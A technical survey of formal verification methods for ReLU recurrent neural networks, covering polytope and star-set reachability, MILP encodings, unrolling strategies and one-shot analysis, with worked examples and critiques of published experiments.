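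The walk has an advantage when the network is unsafe because it can stop at the first unsafe piece, whereas a layer-by-layer method has no outputs until the end. A proof of safety still has to cover every piece. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that full enumeration is feasible for networks with thousands of neurons, but most modern networks have at least ten times as many.

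Zhang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to avoid some of the work. For each polytope, they first compute a box containing all the outputs it can lead to. If the box lies in the safe region, they drop the polytope without propagating it further. This doesn't miss any unsafe outputs, because the box is an over-approximation.

The hybrid zonotopes of Zhang and Xu also avoid a long list by describing all the pieces together. The size of this description grows only in proportion to the total number of unstable ReLUs.

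### Growth in the number of facets

A set can become unmanageable without ever splitting. Suppose every neuron stays active, one input number varies at each step, and the network starts from a single state. After t steps the reachable set is a sum of t line segments. In n dimensions, such a sum can have up to

2·C(t, n − 1)

facets once t ≥ n, where C(t, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the t segments. In the plane this gives 2t edges, which is harmless. With seven neurons it gives 10,010 facets after 15 steps and about 32 million after 50, all on a single polytope.

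Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with evidence ranges below zero. In the hard cases, which interval arithmetic could not settle, the number of facets rose to about 10^5 within the first 15 steps, and their polytope methods failed. In the hard cases with positive evidence, the main obstacle was the number of polytopes. With an opposing spike, the numbers of facets and polytopes both grew, and no single remedy was enough.

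Several methods for feed-forward networks reduce the computation needed to convert between inequalities and corners. Yang and colleagues store a polytope's face lattice, which records all its corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and which of these contain which others. They check whether a neuron splits the polytope by looking at the sign of z at each corner. If both signs occur, the new corners lie on the edges that join a positive corner to a negative one. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, also start from corners and offer exact and approximate algorithms.

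For recurrent networks, Liang and colleagues record only the corners, not which corners share an edge, so they compute a crossing point for every pair with opposite signs. In the two-neuron example, z_1 is negative at four corners of the box and positive at the other four. This gives 16 crossing points, of which only four are true corners. Each cut takes polynomial time, but the number of corners can grow quadratically at every step.

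### Merging pieces and going back when necessary

When the list gets too long, Zhang and colleagues temporarily give up exactness and replace each group of polytopes with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the whole group. Comparing distances between polytopes would take a lot of computation, so they group siblings, which are pieces cut from the same polytope at the previous step. Siblings are connected and therefore fairly close together.

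Merging starts when the number of polytopes exceeds a threshold (50 in the experiments) and continues at every later step. From then on each polytope has exactly one successor, so the number of polytopes stops growing, although the number of facets can still grow.

In the example, the hull of the three pieces after the first step has corners (0, 0.075), (0.15, 0), (0.26, 0), (0.22, 0.06) and (0, 0.26). The largest value of y_1 + y_2 is still 0.28, because taking a hull never changes the maximum of a linear function. So the proof that the sum stays below 0.3 still holds after the pieces are merged.

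Checking the hull can cause a false alarm when the forbidden set has two conditions. Suppose the forbidden states are those with y_1 ≥ 0.05 and y_2 ≥ 0.2. The hull contains the forbidden point (0.05, 0.2), which the network cannot reach, so checking the hull is inconclusive. In the pentagon, y_2 is at most 0.145 when y_1 is at least 0.05, and one coordinate is zero along each segment, so checking the exact pieces proves the network safe.

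Grouping siblings is convenient but not always the best choice. After the second step, the three overlapping segments on the line y_1 = 0 have different parents. Merging them would be exact, but the sibling rule instead joins each to a two-dimensional piece, which adds unreachable states.

To recover from false alarms, Zhang and colleagues use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established verification technique that starts with a coarse set and restores detail only where the proof fails. At the end of the horizon, each output polytope falls into one of these cases:

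- It lies entirely in the safe region, and the algorithm is done with it.
- It lies entirely in the unsafe region, and the network is unsafe. This is conclusive even for a merged polytope, because every hull contains all the successors of its parent and so at least one state that the network really reaches.
- It lies partly in each. If the polytope is exact, the network is unsafe. If it comes from a merge, the algorithm returns to the exact pieces at the step where merging began and propagates them again, exactly at first and with merging once the list passes the threshold.

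The loop terminates because each round replaces at least one merged polytope with exact pieces, and there are only finitely many exact pieces over a finite horizon. If every merge is too coarse, the algorithm computes the entire exact set, so the worst case remains exponential. Merging saves time only when many hulls are precise enough to prove the property.

Liang and colleagues instead simplify individual polyhedra, enclosing each one in a polyhedron of the same dimension with fewer corners. They tested this and a second shortcut on a network with two hidden layers of six neurons and an input of eight numbers at each of six time steps. Together, the two shortcuts reduced the running time from about 14 seconds to just over one second without changing the robustness verdicts.

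The second shortcut, discarding flat pieces, is not valid in a safety proof. In the two-neuron example, it would leave only the pentagon, where y_2 never exceeds 0.17, although the network can reach y_2 = 0.26. If x and the old state are uniformly distributed over the box, about 41% of cases end on the discarded vertical segment. Liang and colleagues use the shortcut only to estimate what proportion of the output set's volume satisfies a property. Flat pieces have no volume, so discarding them doesn't change this proportion, which is not the same as the probability that a random input satisfies the property.

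### Rounding and solver tolerance

The guarantees above assume exact arithmetic, but Zhang and colleagues use floating-point software to solve the MILPs and convert the polytopes. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to numerical errors but consider these errors insignificant, citing a precision of 10^−8 for the MILP solver CPLEX.

With such a tolerance, the solver can miss a very thin piece. If the example allowed inputs from 0 to 0.5 + 10^−9, neuron 2 could become inactive, but z_2 would never fall below −10^−10. The solver might then report only the pattern with both neurons active. Because the network is continuous, the missing states lie extremely close to the neighbouring piece, so a single omission matters only if the unsafe set begins almost exactly there. Over 100 steps, though, rounding errors pass through the weights repeatedly, and each conversion between corners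 and inequalities can add more.

Exact arithmetic removes the problem but is slow. Zhang and colleagues also tried Spacer, a model checker that calculates with unlimited precision and works backwards from the forbidden states. It solved variants of the property about consistent evidence but needed more than 20 hours, mainly because of the unlimited-precision arithmetic. A proof from floating-point software is more convincing the further the computed outputs stay from the unsafe set.

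## Star sets: adding each step's inputs as new variables

Much of the polytope method's running time goes to converting between inequalities and corners. Star sets avoid this conversion by describing points through a list of variables and placing the inequalities on those variables rather than on the points. Researchers were already using star sets for feed-forward networks when Tran and colleagues extended them to recurrent ones.

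A star has a centre c, basis vectors v_1, …, v_m and one variable α_i for each basis vector. It contains every point

c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m

whose variables satisfy a system of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d and stay within their bounds, l_i ≤ α_i ≤ u_i. Any polytope can take this form. In the two-neuron example, the old state lies in [0.1, 0.2] × [1.0, 1.2]. The corresponding star has centre (0.15, 1.1), basis vectors (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.1), and two variables between −1 and 1. It needs no further inequalities.

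The operations in a network step are simple on stars:

- An affine map x → Wx + b turns the centre into Wc + b and each basis vector into Wv_i. The constraints stay the same.
- Intersecting with a half-space g·x ≤ k adds one inequality, (g·v_1)α_1 + … + (g·v_m)α_m ≤ k − g·c.
- A Minkowski sum adds the two centres, puts the two lists of basis vectors side by side, and keeps the constraints of both stars.

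A star can represent a box of 40 input numbers, which has about a trillion corners, using 40 bounded variables. A star can also be much smaller than a list of the set's facets. If seven neurons are always active and one input varies per step, the reachable set can have about 32 million facets after 50 steps, but its star has only 50 basis vectors and 50 pairs of bounds.

The heavier computation comes later, when the verifier queries the set. Finding the largest value of a coordinate, or checking whether the star is empty, requires solving a linear program over all the variables.

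### One step of the exact algorithm

To compute the pre-activations at step t, the algorithm maps the old star through W_h, adds b, and appends the basis vectors of the new input after mapping them through W_x. In the example, the input x in [−1, 1] contributes one variable, α_3. The result is

z_1 = 0.035 + 0.005 α_1 + 0.02 α_2 + 0.2 α_3

z_2 = 0.105 + 0.015 α_1 − 0.04 α_2 − 0.1 α_3

with all three variables between −1 and 1.

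The algorithm then applies the ReLUs one neuron at a time. Since z_1 ranges over [−0.19, 0.26], it makes two copies of the star. One copy gets the inequality z_1 ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged. The other gets z_1 ≤ 0, and the algorithm sets the first coordinate of its centre and of every basis vector to zero.

Neuron 2 splits the copy in which neuron 1 is active. It doesn't split the other copy, because z_2 is at least 0.075 whenever z_1 ≤ 0. The step ends with three stars, which describe the same pentagon and two segments that the polytope method produces.

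Finding the minimum of 0.075 requires solving a linear program. A faster estimate uses only the bounds on the variables and ignores the inequalities, which gives z_2 the range [−0.05, 0.26] on both copies. Tran and colleagues use such estimates to solve fewer linear programs in the exact algorithm. If the estimated range lies on one side of zero, the neuron cannot split the star, so no linear program is needed. If the range includes zero, the neuron may or may not split the star. Splitting on the estimate alone would create an empty star here, which could not change the verdict but would lengthen the list of stars.

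At the next step, the new input adds α_4 to each of the three stars. An exact ReLU adds inequalities but no variables, so after t steps every star has 2 + t variables, two for the initial state and one per input. A constant input only moves the centre. In the random-dot task, only 50 of the 220 input numbers vary, so the stars need 50 variables for the whole 110-step trial.

Because the variables stand for the inputs, the verifier can recover the input sequence that causes any violation. Suppose the forbidden states in the example are those with y_1 + y_2 ≥ 0.27. Adding this inequality to the star in which both neurons are active leaves solutions such as α = (1, −1, 1). This solution corresponds to the old state (0.2, 1.0) and the input x = 1, which move the network to the forbidden state (0.22, 0.06).

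Tran and colleagues use this to construct the complete set of counterexamples, with one star of unsafe inputs for each step. These stars share their variables, so a counterexample must use the same values of α at every step. For example, if a violation requires x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1.5 and neither input can exceed 1, each input ranges over [0.5, 1], but x_1 = x_2 = 0.5 is not a counterexample because their sum is only 1.

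### When the new input depends on the past

A Minkowski sum of stars, like any Minkowski sum, is exact only if the new input is independent of the past. Suppose the hidden state h lies in [0, 1] and the network feeds it back as the next input, so x = h. If the next pre-activation is h − x, its true value is always 0, but using separate variables for h and x gives the range [−1, 1].

The method remains sound, but it is exact only if the verifier writes the state and the input in terms of the same variables. Zhang and Xu use hybrid zonotopes to do this for closed-loop networks. They match the constraints the two sets share, so that the state and the input always come from the same starting state.

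Joint constraints on external inputs are easier to handle because a star keeps the variables of all earlier steps. In the one-neuron example with x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1, the verifier adds α_1 + α_2 ≥ 1 to each star at the second step, which gives the exact range [1, 2] for h_2 without a running sum. The published algorithm takes a separate input set for each step, so a user would have to add support for joint constraints.

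Stacked recurrent layers also create dependence. At step t, the second layer reads the first layer's current state and its own previous state. Both states depend on the same earlier inputs, so treating them as independent would again make the set too large. Tran and colleagues describe their algorithm in detail for a single recurrent layer, though three of the six speaker-recognition networks in their main experiments have two.

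### Worst-case growth

In the worst case, there are 2^(Tn+p) output stars after T steps. Each of the n hidden neurons can double the number of stars at every step, which gives at most 2^(Tn) stars for the hidden state. The p ReLUs of the output layer can then multiply this number by 2^p. The exponent contains p only once because the outputs don't feed back into the hidden state, so output-layer splits from earlier steps don't carry over.

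The size of each star grows much more slowly. A split adds one inequality to each of the two resulting stars, so a step adds at most n, plus the inequalities of the input set. If no input set has more than m inequalities, an output star after T steps has at most

T(n + m) + p

inequalities. A box needs only bounds, so its m can be zero. With 40 inputs per step, a star has 800 variables after 20 steps, which is still a modest size for a linear program. The obstacle is the number of stars.

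### One star per step

The approximate version keeps a single star by using the triangle relaxation instead of splitting. For each unstable ReLU, it adds a variable for the neuron's output and links it to the pre-activation with the relaxation's three inequalities. Each step therefore adds at most n variables and 3n inequalities, on top of those for the new input.

In the two-neuron example, both ReLUs are unstable at the first step. Their outputs become α_4 and α_5, and six inequalities connect them to α_1, α_2 and α_3. The second input adds α_6, and neuron 1 is unstable again, which adds α_7. After two steps there is one star with seven variables, while the exact version has six stars with four variables each.

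The relaxation loses little accuracy here. At the second step, the true maximum of z_1 is 0.052. Maximizing z_1 over the approximate star gives 0.0526, whereas interval arithmetic gave 0.078.

The triangle inequalities depend on the lower and upper bounds of each pre-activation. Computing tight bounds requires solving two linear programs per neuron, and these programs get larger with every step. Tran and colleagues therefore let the user choose a relaxation factor between 0 and 1. At 0, the algorithm solves linear programs for every neuron whose estimated range includes zero. At 1, it uses only the estimates. In between, it solves linear programs only for the neurons with the largest estimated triangles. The method is sound at every setting because looser bounds only make the triangles larger.

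Estimates alone can be very loose. After the first step of the example, the new state is (α_4, α_5), with both variables in [0, 0.26]. The estimate doesn't use the inequalities relating them, so its upper bound on z_1 is 0.078, the same as with interval arithmetic. But where ReLUs are stable, the basis vectors preserve the relations between neurons. The rotating network whose interval box became about 124 times as wide over 20 steps has no unstable ReLUs, and the estimates are exact at every step.

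(Anyone implementing the method from the paper should check some details. The pseudocode reverses the relaxation factor, so that a factor of 1 would solve all the linear programs. It also misprints the constant in the third triangle inequality, which should be u(c − l)/(u − l), where c is the neuron's value at the centre. And the score for ranking neurons, u(u − l)/2, is not the area of the triangle, which is −lu/2. The score can rank a neuron highly even when l is so close to zero that relaxing it costs almost nothing. This affects accuracy but not soundness.)

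### The 2023 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested both versions on their speaker-recognition networks, which have 20 outputs, one for each possible speaker. They used 25 randomly generated vectors as reference inputs, repeating each vector at every step and allowing a perturbation of at most 0.01. Since real speech changes from step to step, the results are better evidence about the verification method than about how robust speaker recognition is.

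They ran the exact version on a small network with one recurrent layer. At 20 steps, it was about 10 times faster on average than a tool that unrolls the network and solves a MILP. The abstract's speed claim is based on this result. Times varied widely across the 25 inputs, with a mean of about 25 seconds and a median of 0.18 seconds. Five inputs took 99% of the total time.

None of those five inputs was robust. At 20 steps, every proof of robustness took less than half a second, while every run of more than 20 seconds ended with counterexamples. Most of the output stars in these slow runs contained violations, including all 4,181 for the slowest input. The algorithm advances all its stars together, so it cannot report a violation at step 20 until it has processed them all up to that step. Following one star to the end before starting the next would probably have found these violations much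 sooner.

For the slowest input, the numbers of stars at 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps are Fibonacci numbers five places apart in the sequence. This would happen if each split produced one piece that could split again at the next step and one that had to wait one step longer.

For the approximate version, Tran and colleagues used six larger networks with one or two recurrent layers, followed by five layers of 32 ReLUs. They checked every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, and compared the results with a tool that infers invariants. At 20 steps, the number of inputs proved robust (out of 25) and the average times were:

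| Recurrent neurons | Proved, all linear programs | Proved, estimates only | Proved, invariant tool | Seconds, all linear programs | Seconds, estimates only | Seconds, invariant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 23 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 4.98 |
| 2 + 2 | 9 | 6 | 25 | 91.68 | 0.28 | 8.31 |
| 4 | 25 | 24 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 150.75 |
| 4 + 2 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 14.28 | 0.33 | 14.07 |
| 4 + 4 | 21 | 12 | 8 | 509.02 | 0.43 | 2.61 |
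| 8 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 10.60 | 0.07 | 14.37 |

Across all 2,850 combinations of network, input and horizon, the star method proved robustness in 2,463 cases when it solved all the linear programs and in 1,978 when it used only estimates. The invariant tool proved robustness in 2,191.

The abstract gives a speed-up of 100 to 5,000 times over earlier tools for the approximate method, but this range isn't representative of all the results. The largest speed-up in the detailed results is 4,981 times, for the network with four recurrent neurons at 19 steps, when the method used only estimates. When it solved all the linear programs, the star method was almost 200 times slower than the invariant tool on the 4 + 4 network at 20 steps.

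The invariant tool is also a doubtful baseline. It reported that the small network was robust for all 25 inputs at every horizon, although the exact star analysis found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. The invariant tool gave the same result when Tran and colleagues raised the perturbation from 0.01 to 1. Two sound tools cannot give conflicting results for the same property, so either at least one has an error or they check different properties. The invariant tool's perfect scores on the first two networks in the table therefore do not show that the star method missed provable cases.

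A second recurrent layer makes the star method much slower. With all linear programs, adding a second layer of 4 neurons to the first increased the average time at 20 steps from 0.13 seconds to more than eight minutes. Tran and colleagues don't explain the slowdown, but duplicated variables could contribute. If the method treats the first layer's state as a new independent input to the second layer at every step, it would add 40 variables at step 1, 80 at step 2 and so on, for a total of 8,400 by step 20. The network has received only 800 input numbers by then.

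Solving fewer linear programs did not always save time. On the 4 + 4 network at 15 steps, a relaxation factor of 0.5 increased the average running time from 70 to 114 seconds and reduced the number of proofs from 25 to 17. Looser bounds can make more ReLUs appear unstable, and each of these adds a variable and three inequalities to the remaining linear programs. The method was fast on every network only when it used estimates alone. Its running time then also stayed the same as the perturbation grew, because it solved no linear programs to build or check the sets.

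### Sparse stars and current tools

Choi and colleagues followed up this work in *Reachability analysis of recurrent neural networks* (2025), using sparse star sets. Zhang and Xu say these make the method more scalable. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues describe how a newer verification tool from the same group implements sparse star sets. The tool drops dependent basis vectors, stores only the nonzero entries of the constraint matrix, and can remove variables according to their depth level.

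Ordinary stars waste memory by storing zero basis vectors, as the two-neuron example shows. After both neurons pass through the triangle relaxation, the state depends directly only on α_4 and α_5. The basis vectors of α_1, α_2 and α_3 are now zero, although these variables still affect the state through the inequalities.

The constraint matrix is also mostly zeros. If a layer has four neurons and 40 inputs per step, and every ReLU is unstable for 20 steps, the approximate star has 880 variables and 240 inequalities. Each inequality involves at most 45 variables: the new output, the four previous states and the 40 current inputs. Only about 3.4% of the matrix entries are nonzero.

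Removing variables changes the result, unlike storing the same constraints in less memory. If the verifier removed α_1, α_2 and α_3 in the example and kept only the bounds on α_4 and α_5, the star would become the box that interval arithmetic gives, which is sound but looser.

StarV's evaluation shows the same trade-off on an LSTM and a GRU that classify handwritten digits. Sparse stars with linear programs proved the most cases. Among the sparse-star settings, removing variables and relying on estimates proved the fewest cases but used less memory and scaled better. The sequences had only two steps, so the experiment does not show how sparse stars behave over horizons of 20 steps or more.

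StarV can also check temporal properties, such as whether a condition always holds or eventually holds, and compute the probability that a system satisfies them. So far it can do this only for control systems whose controller is a feed-forward network, but the developers plan to extend it to recurrent networks.

Tran and colleagues originally wrote their algorithms for the NNV toolbox, which now has a recurrent layer that users build from the network's weight matrices. Its tutorial combines a ReLU recurrent layer with feed-forward layers that classify the final hidden state, and analyses the whole network with approximate stars. It checks five sequences at horizons of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps. According to the tutorial, most sequences typically pass at 5 steps, and "unknown" results become more common at 20 as over-approximation accumulates.

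The tutorial's robustness check takes a reference sequence, the correct label and one perturbation size for all steps. This doesn't cover a task with phases, where the evidence varies at some steps and stays constant at others. But the underlying algorithm accepts a different star at each step, so a user could verify such a task by supplying the input sets directly.

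## Encoding a whole input sequence for a solver

A verifier can describe the whole sequence with linear constraints and use a solver to check whether any allowed input sequence violates the property, instead of computing a set of hidden states at each step. Each unstable ReLU adds a binary variable, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

### One ReLU as four inequalities

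Suppose the pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Let δ be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

For the first neuron of the two-neuron example, l = −0.19 and u = 0.26, which gives

y_1 ≥ 0, y_1 ≥ z_1, y_1 ≤ 0.26 δ_1, y_1 ≤ z_1 + 0.19(1 − δ_1)

If δ_1 = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y_1 = z_1, and the first then requires z_1 ≥ 0. If δ_1 = 0, the first and third force y_1 = 0, and the second requires z_1 ≤ 0. The remaining inequality in each case only repeats a known bound on z_1. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proves that this encoding is exact whenever the bounds are valid. Invalid bounds would make it unsound. With u = 0.2, for instance, the constraints would exclude every state with z_1 between 0.2 and 0.26, so the solver would miss a violation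 there.

(A footnote by Hosseini and colleagues replaces the last two inequalities with y = δz. That is a product of two variables, so a linear solver needs the form above.)

### Why loose bounds slow the solver

Most MILP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. If this relaxed problem contains no violation, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks one δ, fixes it to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and repeats the check on each. It drops a branch once that branch's relaxed problem contains no violation.

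When δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the third inequality gives δ ≥ y/u. Substituting this into the fourth gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle relaxation. Branch and bound therefore starts from the triangle relaxation and makes it exact one neuron at a time.

Take the version of the example in which states with h_1 + h_2 ≥ 0.3 are forbidden, which the triangle relaxation alone could not prove safe. Here are the relaxed maxima before and after the solver branches on neuron 2, first with the bounds from interval arithmetic and then with the valid but loose bounds −1 and 1 for both neurons:

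| Problem | Interval bounds | Bounds −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron fixed | 0.329 | 1.14 |
| Neuron 2 active | 0.297 | 0.67 |
| Neuron 2 inactive | 0.26 | 0.63 |

With the interval bounds, both branches fall below 0.3, so the proof takes three linear programs. With the loose bounds, neither branch falls below 0.3, so the solver also has to fix neuron 1. This brings the total to seven linear programs, the most that two neurons can require.

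*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) explains that, in general, tighter bounds shrink the gap between the true optimum and the relaxed one, which lets the solver discard more branches. Tight bounds also reveal stable ReLUs, which need no binary variable. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) attributes substantial improvements in the final solve to these two effects together.

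Some early encodings were looser than necessary. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares the inequalities above with a variant that replaces both −l and u with the larger of the two. This makes little difference for neuron 1, where the maximum relaxed output at z = 0 rises from 0.11 to 0.13. But neuron 2 has lopsided bounds of −0.05 and 0.26, so its maximum at z = 0 rises from 0.042 to 0.13.

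Tight bounds take time to compute but can save time in the solver. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) studies when the time saved makes up for the time spent, comparing networks with different architectures, regularization and degrees of pruning. In a recurrent network, this tradeoff matters most at late steps, where interval bounds have had the most steps to widen.

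### Assembling the unrolled problem

Unrolling gives each step its own copy of the variables. For t = 1, …, T the constraints are

z_t = W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b

h_t ≥ 0, h_t ≥ z_t, h_t ≤ u_t δ_t, h_t ≤ z_t − l_t(1 − δ_t)

A_t x_t ≤ d_t

where the products in the second line apply to each neuron separately. The weights are the same in every copy, but the bounds l_t and u_t are not, and a neuron may be active at one step and inactive at the next. The third line is the input constraint, so a new phase changes only A_t and d_t. Consecutive copies have only the hidden state between them in common.

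A joint constraint is one further row, with no need for a running sum. For the random-dot task with a minimum average θ, it is

e_11 + e_12 + … + e_60 ≥ 50θ

The property with a single opposing spike also fits. Suppose ordinary evidence lies in [a, b] and a spike in [−c, −d]. One binary variable p_t per stimulus step then selects the range:

a − (a + c)p_t ≤ e_t ≤ b − (b + d)p_t, with p_11 + … + p_60 = 1

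This covers all 50 positions of the spike in one problem, at the price of 50 more binary variables.

Finally, the encoding includes the negated property, because the solver searches for a violation. To prove that the network chooses 1, the verifier must show that none of the last ten outputs can fall below 0.5. The negation is that at least one of them does, a disjunction that linear constraints cannot express directly. The verifier can either solve ten problems, each minimizing one output, or add ten binary variables that select which output falls below 0.5. The property holds if the constraints have no solution; otherwise, the solution contains a complete input sequence that violates it.

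Sometimes the solver doesn't have to branch. In the one-neuron example, where h_t = ReLU(h_(t−1) + x_t) and x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1, the inequalities of the form y ≥ z give h_2 ≥ h_1 + x_2 ≥ x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1, which contradicts the forbidden h_2 ≤ 0.5. Step-by-step propagation with separate input sets failed on the same problem.

The random-dot network is much harder. With seven neurons and 100 steps left after the fixed fixation phase, it has up to 700 binary variables and more than 10^210 combinations of their values. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that SMT solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, could handle networks of about a thousand neurons. A network of 700 would be within that limit, but they considered unrolled networks very challenging because of their depth.

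### Two ways to unroll into a feed-forward network

A verifier for feed-forward networks expects all inputs at the first layer, whereas a recurrent network reads them one at a time. An unrolled network therefore has to hold the later inputs until their turn comes. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, define two ways to do this:

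- Input on Start multiplies every input by W_x in the first layer. The products then wait, and each later layer adds the next one to the state.
- Input on Demand passes the raw inputs along, and each layer multiplies the next one by W_x when it needs it.

Both encodings compute the same function, but Input on Start has to carry n numbers per waiting step, where n is the number of hidden neurons, while the other carries only as many as one input contains. In the experiment, a network with 16 hidden neurons balances a pendulum and reads two numbers per step, the angle and the angular velocity, so Input on Start carries eight times as many numbers per waiting step.

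(The definitions, taken literally, send the waiting numbers through ReLU layers, which would set negative ones to zero. An implementation has to give those nodes the identity function or represent each number v as ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v).)

Akintunde and colleagues checked whether the pendulum could tip more than a given angle to the left after up to eight steps. At eight steps, Input on Demand took about 0.7 seconds for each of the four angles, while Input on Start took between 240 and 693 seconds. Input on Demand was faster in all but five of their measurements, although they write that it was faster in all cases. The five exceptions were at two or three steps, where both methods took a few seconds at most. In one of the violations they found, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the network pushes it to the left three times in a row without ever correcting the fall.

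The encoding grew quickly even with the better method. The network's actions change the pendulum's state, so the verifier needs the action at every step, and the algorithm adds a newly unrolled network each time. Over eight steps this makes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer, although only eight hidden states are distinct. For both methods, the variable counts that Akintunde and colleagues report exactly fit a cubic polynomial in the number of steps. At eight steps, the encoding has 4,970 variables with Input on Demand and 11,130 with Input on Start. The growth is cubic because T steps require T networks, each with up to T layers, and each layer can hold up to T inputs until they are needed.

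### Creating each hidden state once

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoid the repetition by encoding the recurrence directly. Let I_(i,t) be the set of values that layer i can produce at step t, and R_i the function that the layer computes. For a recurrent layer,

I_(i,t) = R_i(I_(i−1,t), I_(i,t−1))

so the layer combines the output of the layer below at the same step with its own output from the step before. A feed-forward layer depends only on the first of these. The verifier never computes the sets as lists of polytopes. It writes the rule as constraints, with one group of variables for each layer and step, and later constraints refer back to those variables.

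This encoding handles several recurrent layers without treating their states as independent, because the second layer takes as input the same variables that determine the first layer's next state. The input constraint can differ at every step and may be a finite union of polytopes. To extend the horizon by one step, the verifier adds one more group of constraints instead of building a longer network. It doesn't need to hold inputs for later steps or duplicate earlier steps. For the pendulum network over eight steps, the hidden states would need at most 8 × 16 = 128 binary variables, compared with up to 576 for 36 copies of the layer.

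Hosseini and Lomuscio claim greater efficiency on the basis of this saving, but their paper, an extended abstract, contains no measurements. Hosseini and colleagues supplied them in 2025. They show that the number of variables grows at most linearly with the number of steps, and they timed three methods on a simulated lunar lander in wind. The controller has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, and the property limits the lander's tilt after t steps. With a limit of π/30, the running times in seconds were:

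| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive encoding (2023) | Recursive encoding with bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

At five steps, the recursive encoding was about 100 times faster than unrolling. The figures for the 2023 method come from Hosseini and colleagues' own implementation of it.

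The 2025 method first propagates bounds through all the steps. If these prove the property, no MILP is needed, which explains the very short times at the top of the table. If not, the bounds show which ReLUs are stable, so their binary variables can be removed. Hosseini and colleagues describe the speed-up at larger horizons as around an order of magnitude, but at ten steps their measurements show a factor of 3.5 to 4.1 over the plain recursive encoding. With the limit of π/30, the 2025 method's running time still grew about fourfold between seven and ten steps, and the table includes nothing close to 100 steps.

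A small example network from the paper illustrates how interval arithmetic and the solver work together. The network reads x_1 and x_2 in [0, 1] at each step, computes y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1) and y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2), and updates its state by z_t = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + z_(t−1)) from z_0 = 0. Interval arithmetic bounds y_1 − y_2 above by 1, so its upper bound on the state rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 at the third, which is too loose to prove z_3 ≤ 2. But it also shows that x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so the second ReLU needs no binary variable. The solver then considers two cases for the first ReLU. If x_2 ≥ x_1, then y_1 − y_2 = −2x_1, and otherwise it is −(x_1 + x_2). Neither is positive, so the state is 0 at every step.

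(Their pseudocode for the bound check tests a condition c·x ≤ d only at the lowest and highest corners of the box. If c has both positive and negative entries, the maximum lies at a different corner, and the test as printed is unsound.)

### The whole sequence at once or one step at a time

A verifier can solve for the whole sequence exactly with binary variables, or use relaxations that take less computation. The alternative is to enclose the states after each step in a simple set and start the next step from that set. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) compare the two approaches in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*. They call the second approach recursive, but it is different from the recursive encoding, which gives the solver all the steps together.

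Their theorem concerns separable verifiers, which encode each operation in the network with its own constraints and share no auxiliary variables between operations. The binary encoding and the triangle relaxation are both separable. For any separable verifier, the set computed in one shot lies inside the set computed step by step, if both sets use the same fixed directions for their sides.

The proof starts from any solution of the one-shot problem, which assigns a value to the state at every step. Its first k steps satisfy the constraints that the step-by-step method used to enclose the state at step k, so the state at step k lies inside that enclosure. The remaining steps then form a valid solution of the step-by-step method's next problem, with the same final state. Every final state possible in the one-shot problem is therefore also possible in the step-by-step method. The converse does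 not hold because the enclosure also contains states that no solution of the first k steps produces.

The two-neuron example shows this gap, since the upper bound on z_1 at the second step was 0.078 with boxes and 0.0526 with the triangle relaxation over both steps. The second figure came from the approximate star method, which this comparison groups with one-shot encodings because it keeps the variables and inequalities of all earlier steps.

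One-shot analysis can give looser bounds than step-by-step analysis, depending on the verifier. Chen and colleagues found this when they applied forward linear bound propagation, which carries linear bounds from the inputs towards the outputs, to a network that imitates an oscillator. They could not find a separable optimization problem that corresponds to this method, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

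The main drawback of encoding the whole sequence at once is computation time. For a network that models a pole balanced on a moving cart, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, eight steps of the triangle relaxation took 161.3 seconds in one shot and 3.1 seconds step by step. But the one-shot bounds were still informative after 30 steps, while the step-by-step bounds became far too loose within eight. Chen and colleagues recommend analysing as many steps together as time and memory allow. Using more directions for the enclosing sets also narrows the gap between the two sets of bounds, but good directions are hard to choose when the state has many dimensions.

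Joint constraints are another reason to encode the whole input sequence at once. A constraint that links 50 inputs can only shrink the set computed this way, whereas a step-by-step method that encloses states in boxes can't use the constraint, even if it tracks a running sum.

### Giving a model checker one step

All these encodings grow with the horizon. A model checker instead receives one copy of the step as a transition relation, a formula that holds for h, x and h′ exactly when input x takes the network from state h to state h′. It also receives the starting state and the forbidden states. If the input constraint changes between phases, a step counter in the state can select the constraint for the current phase.

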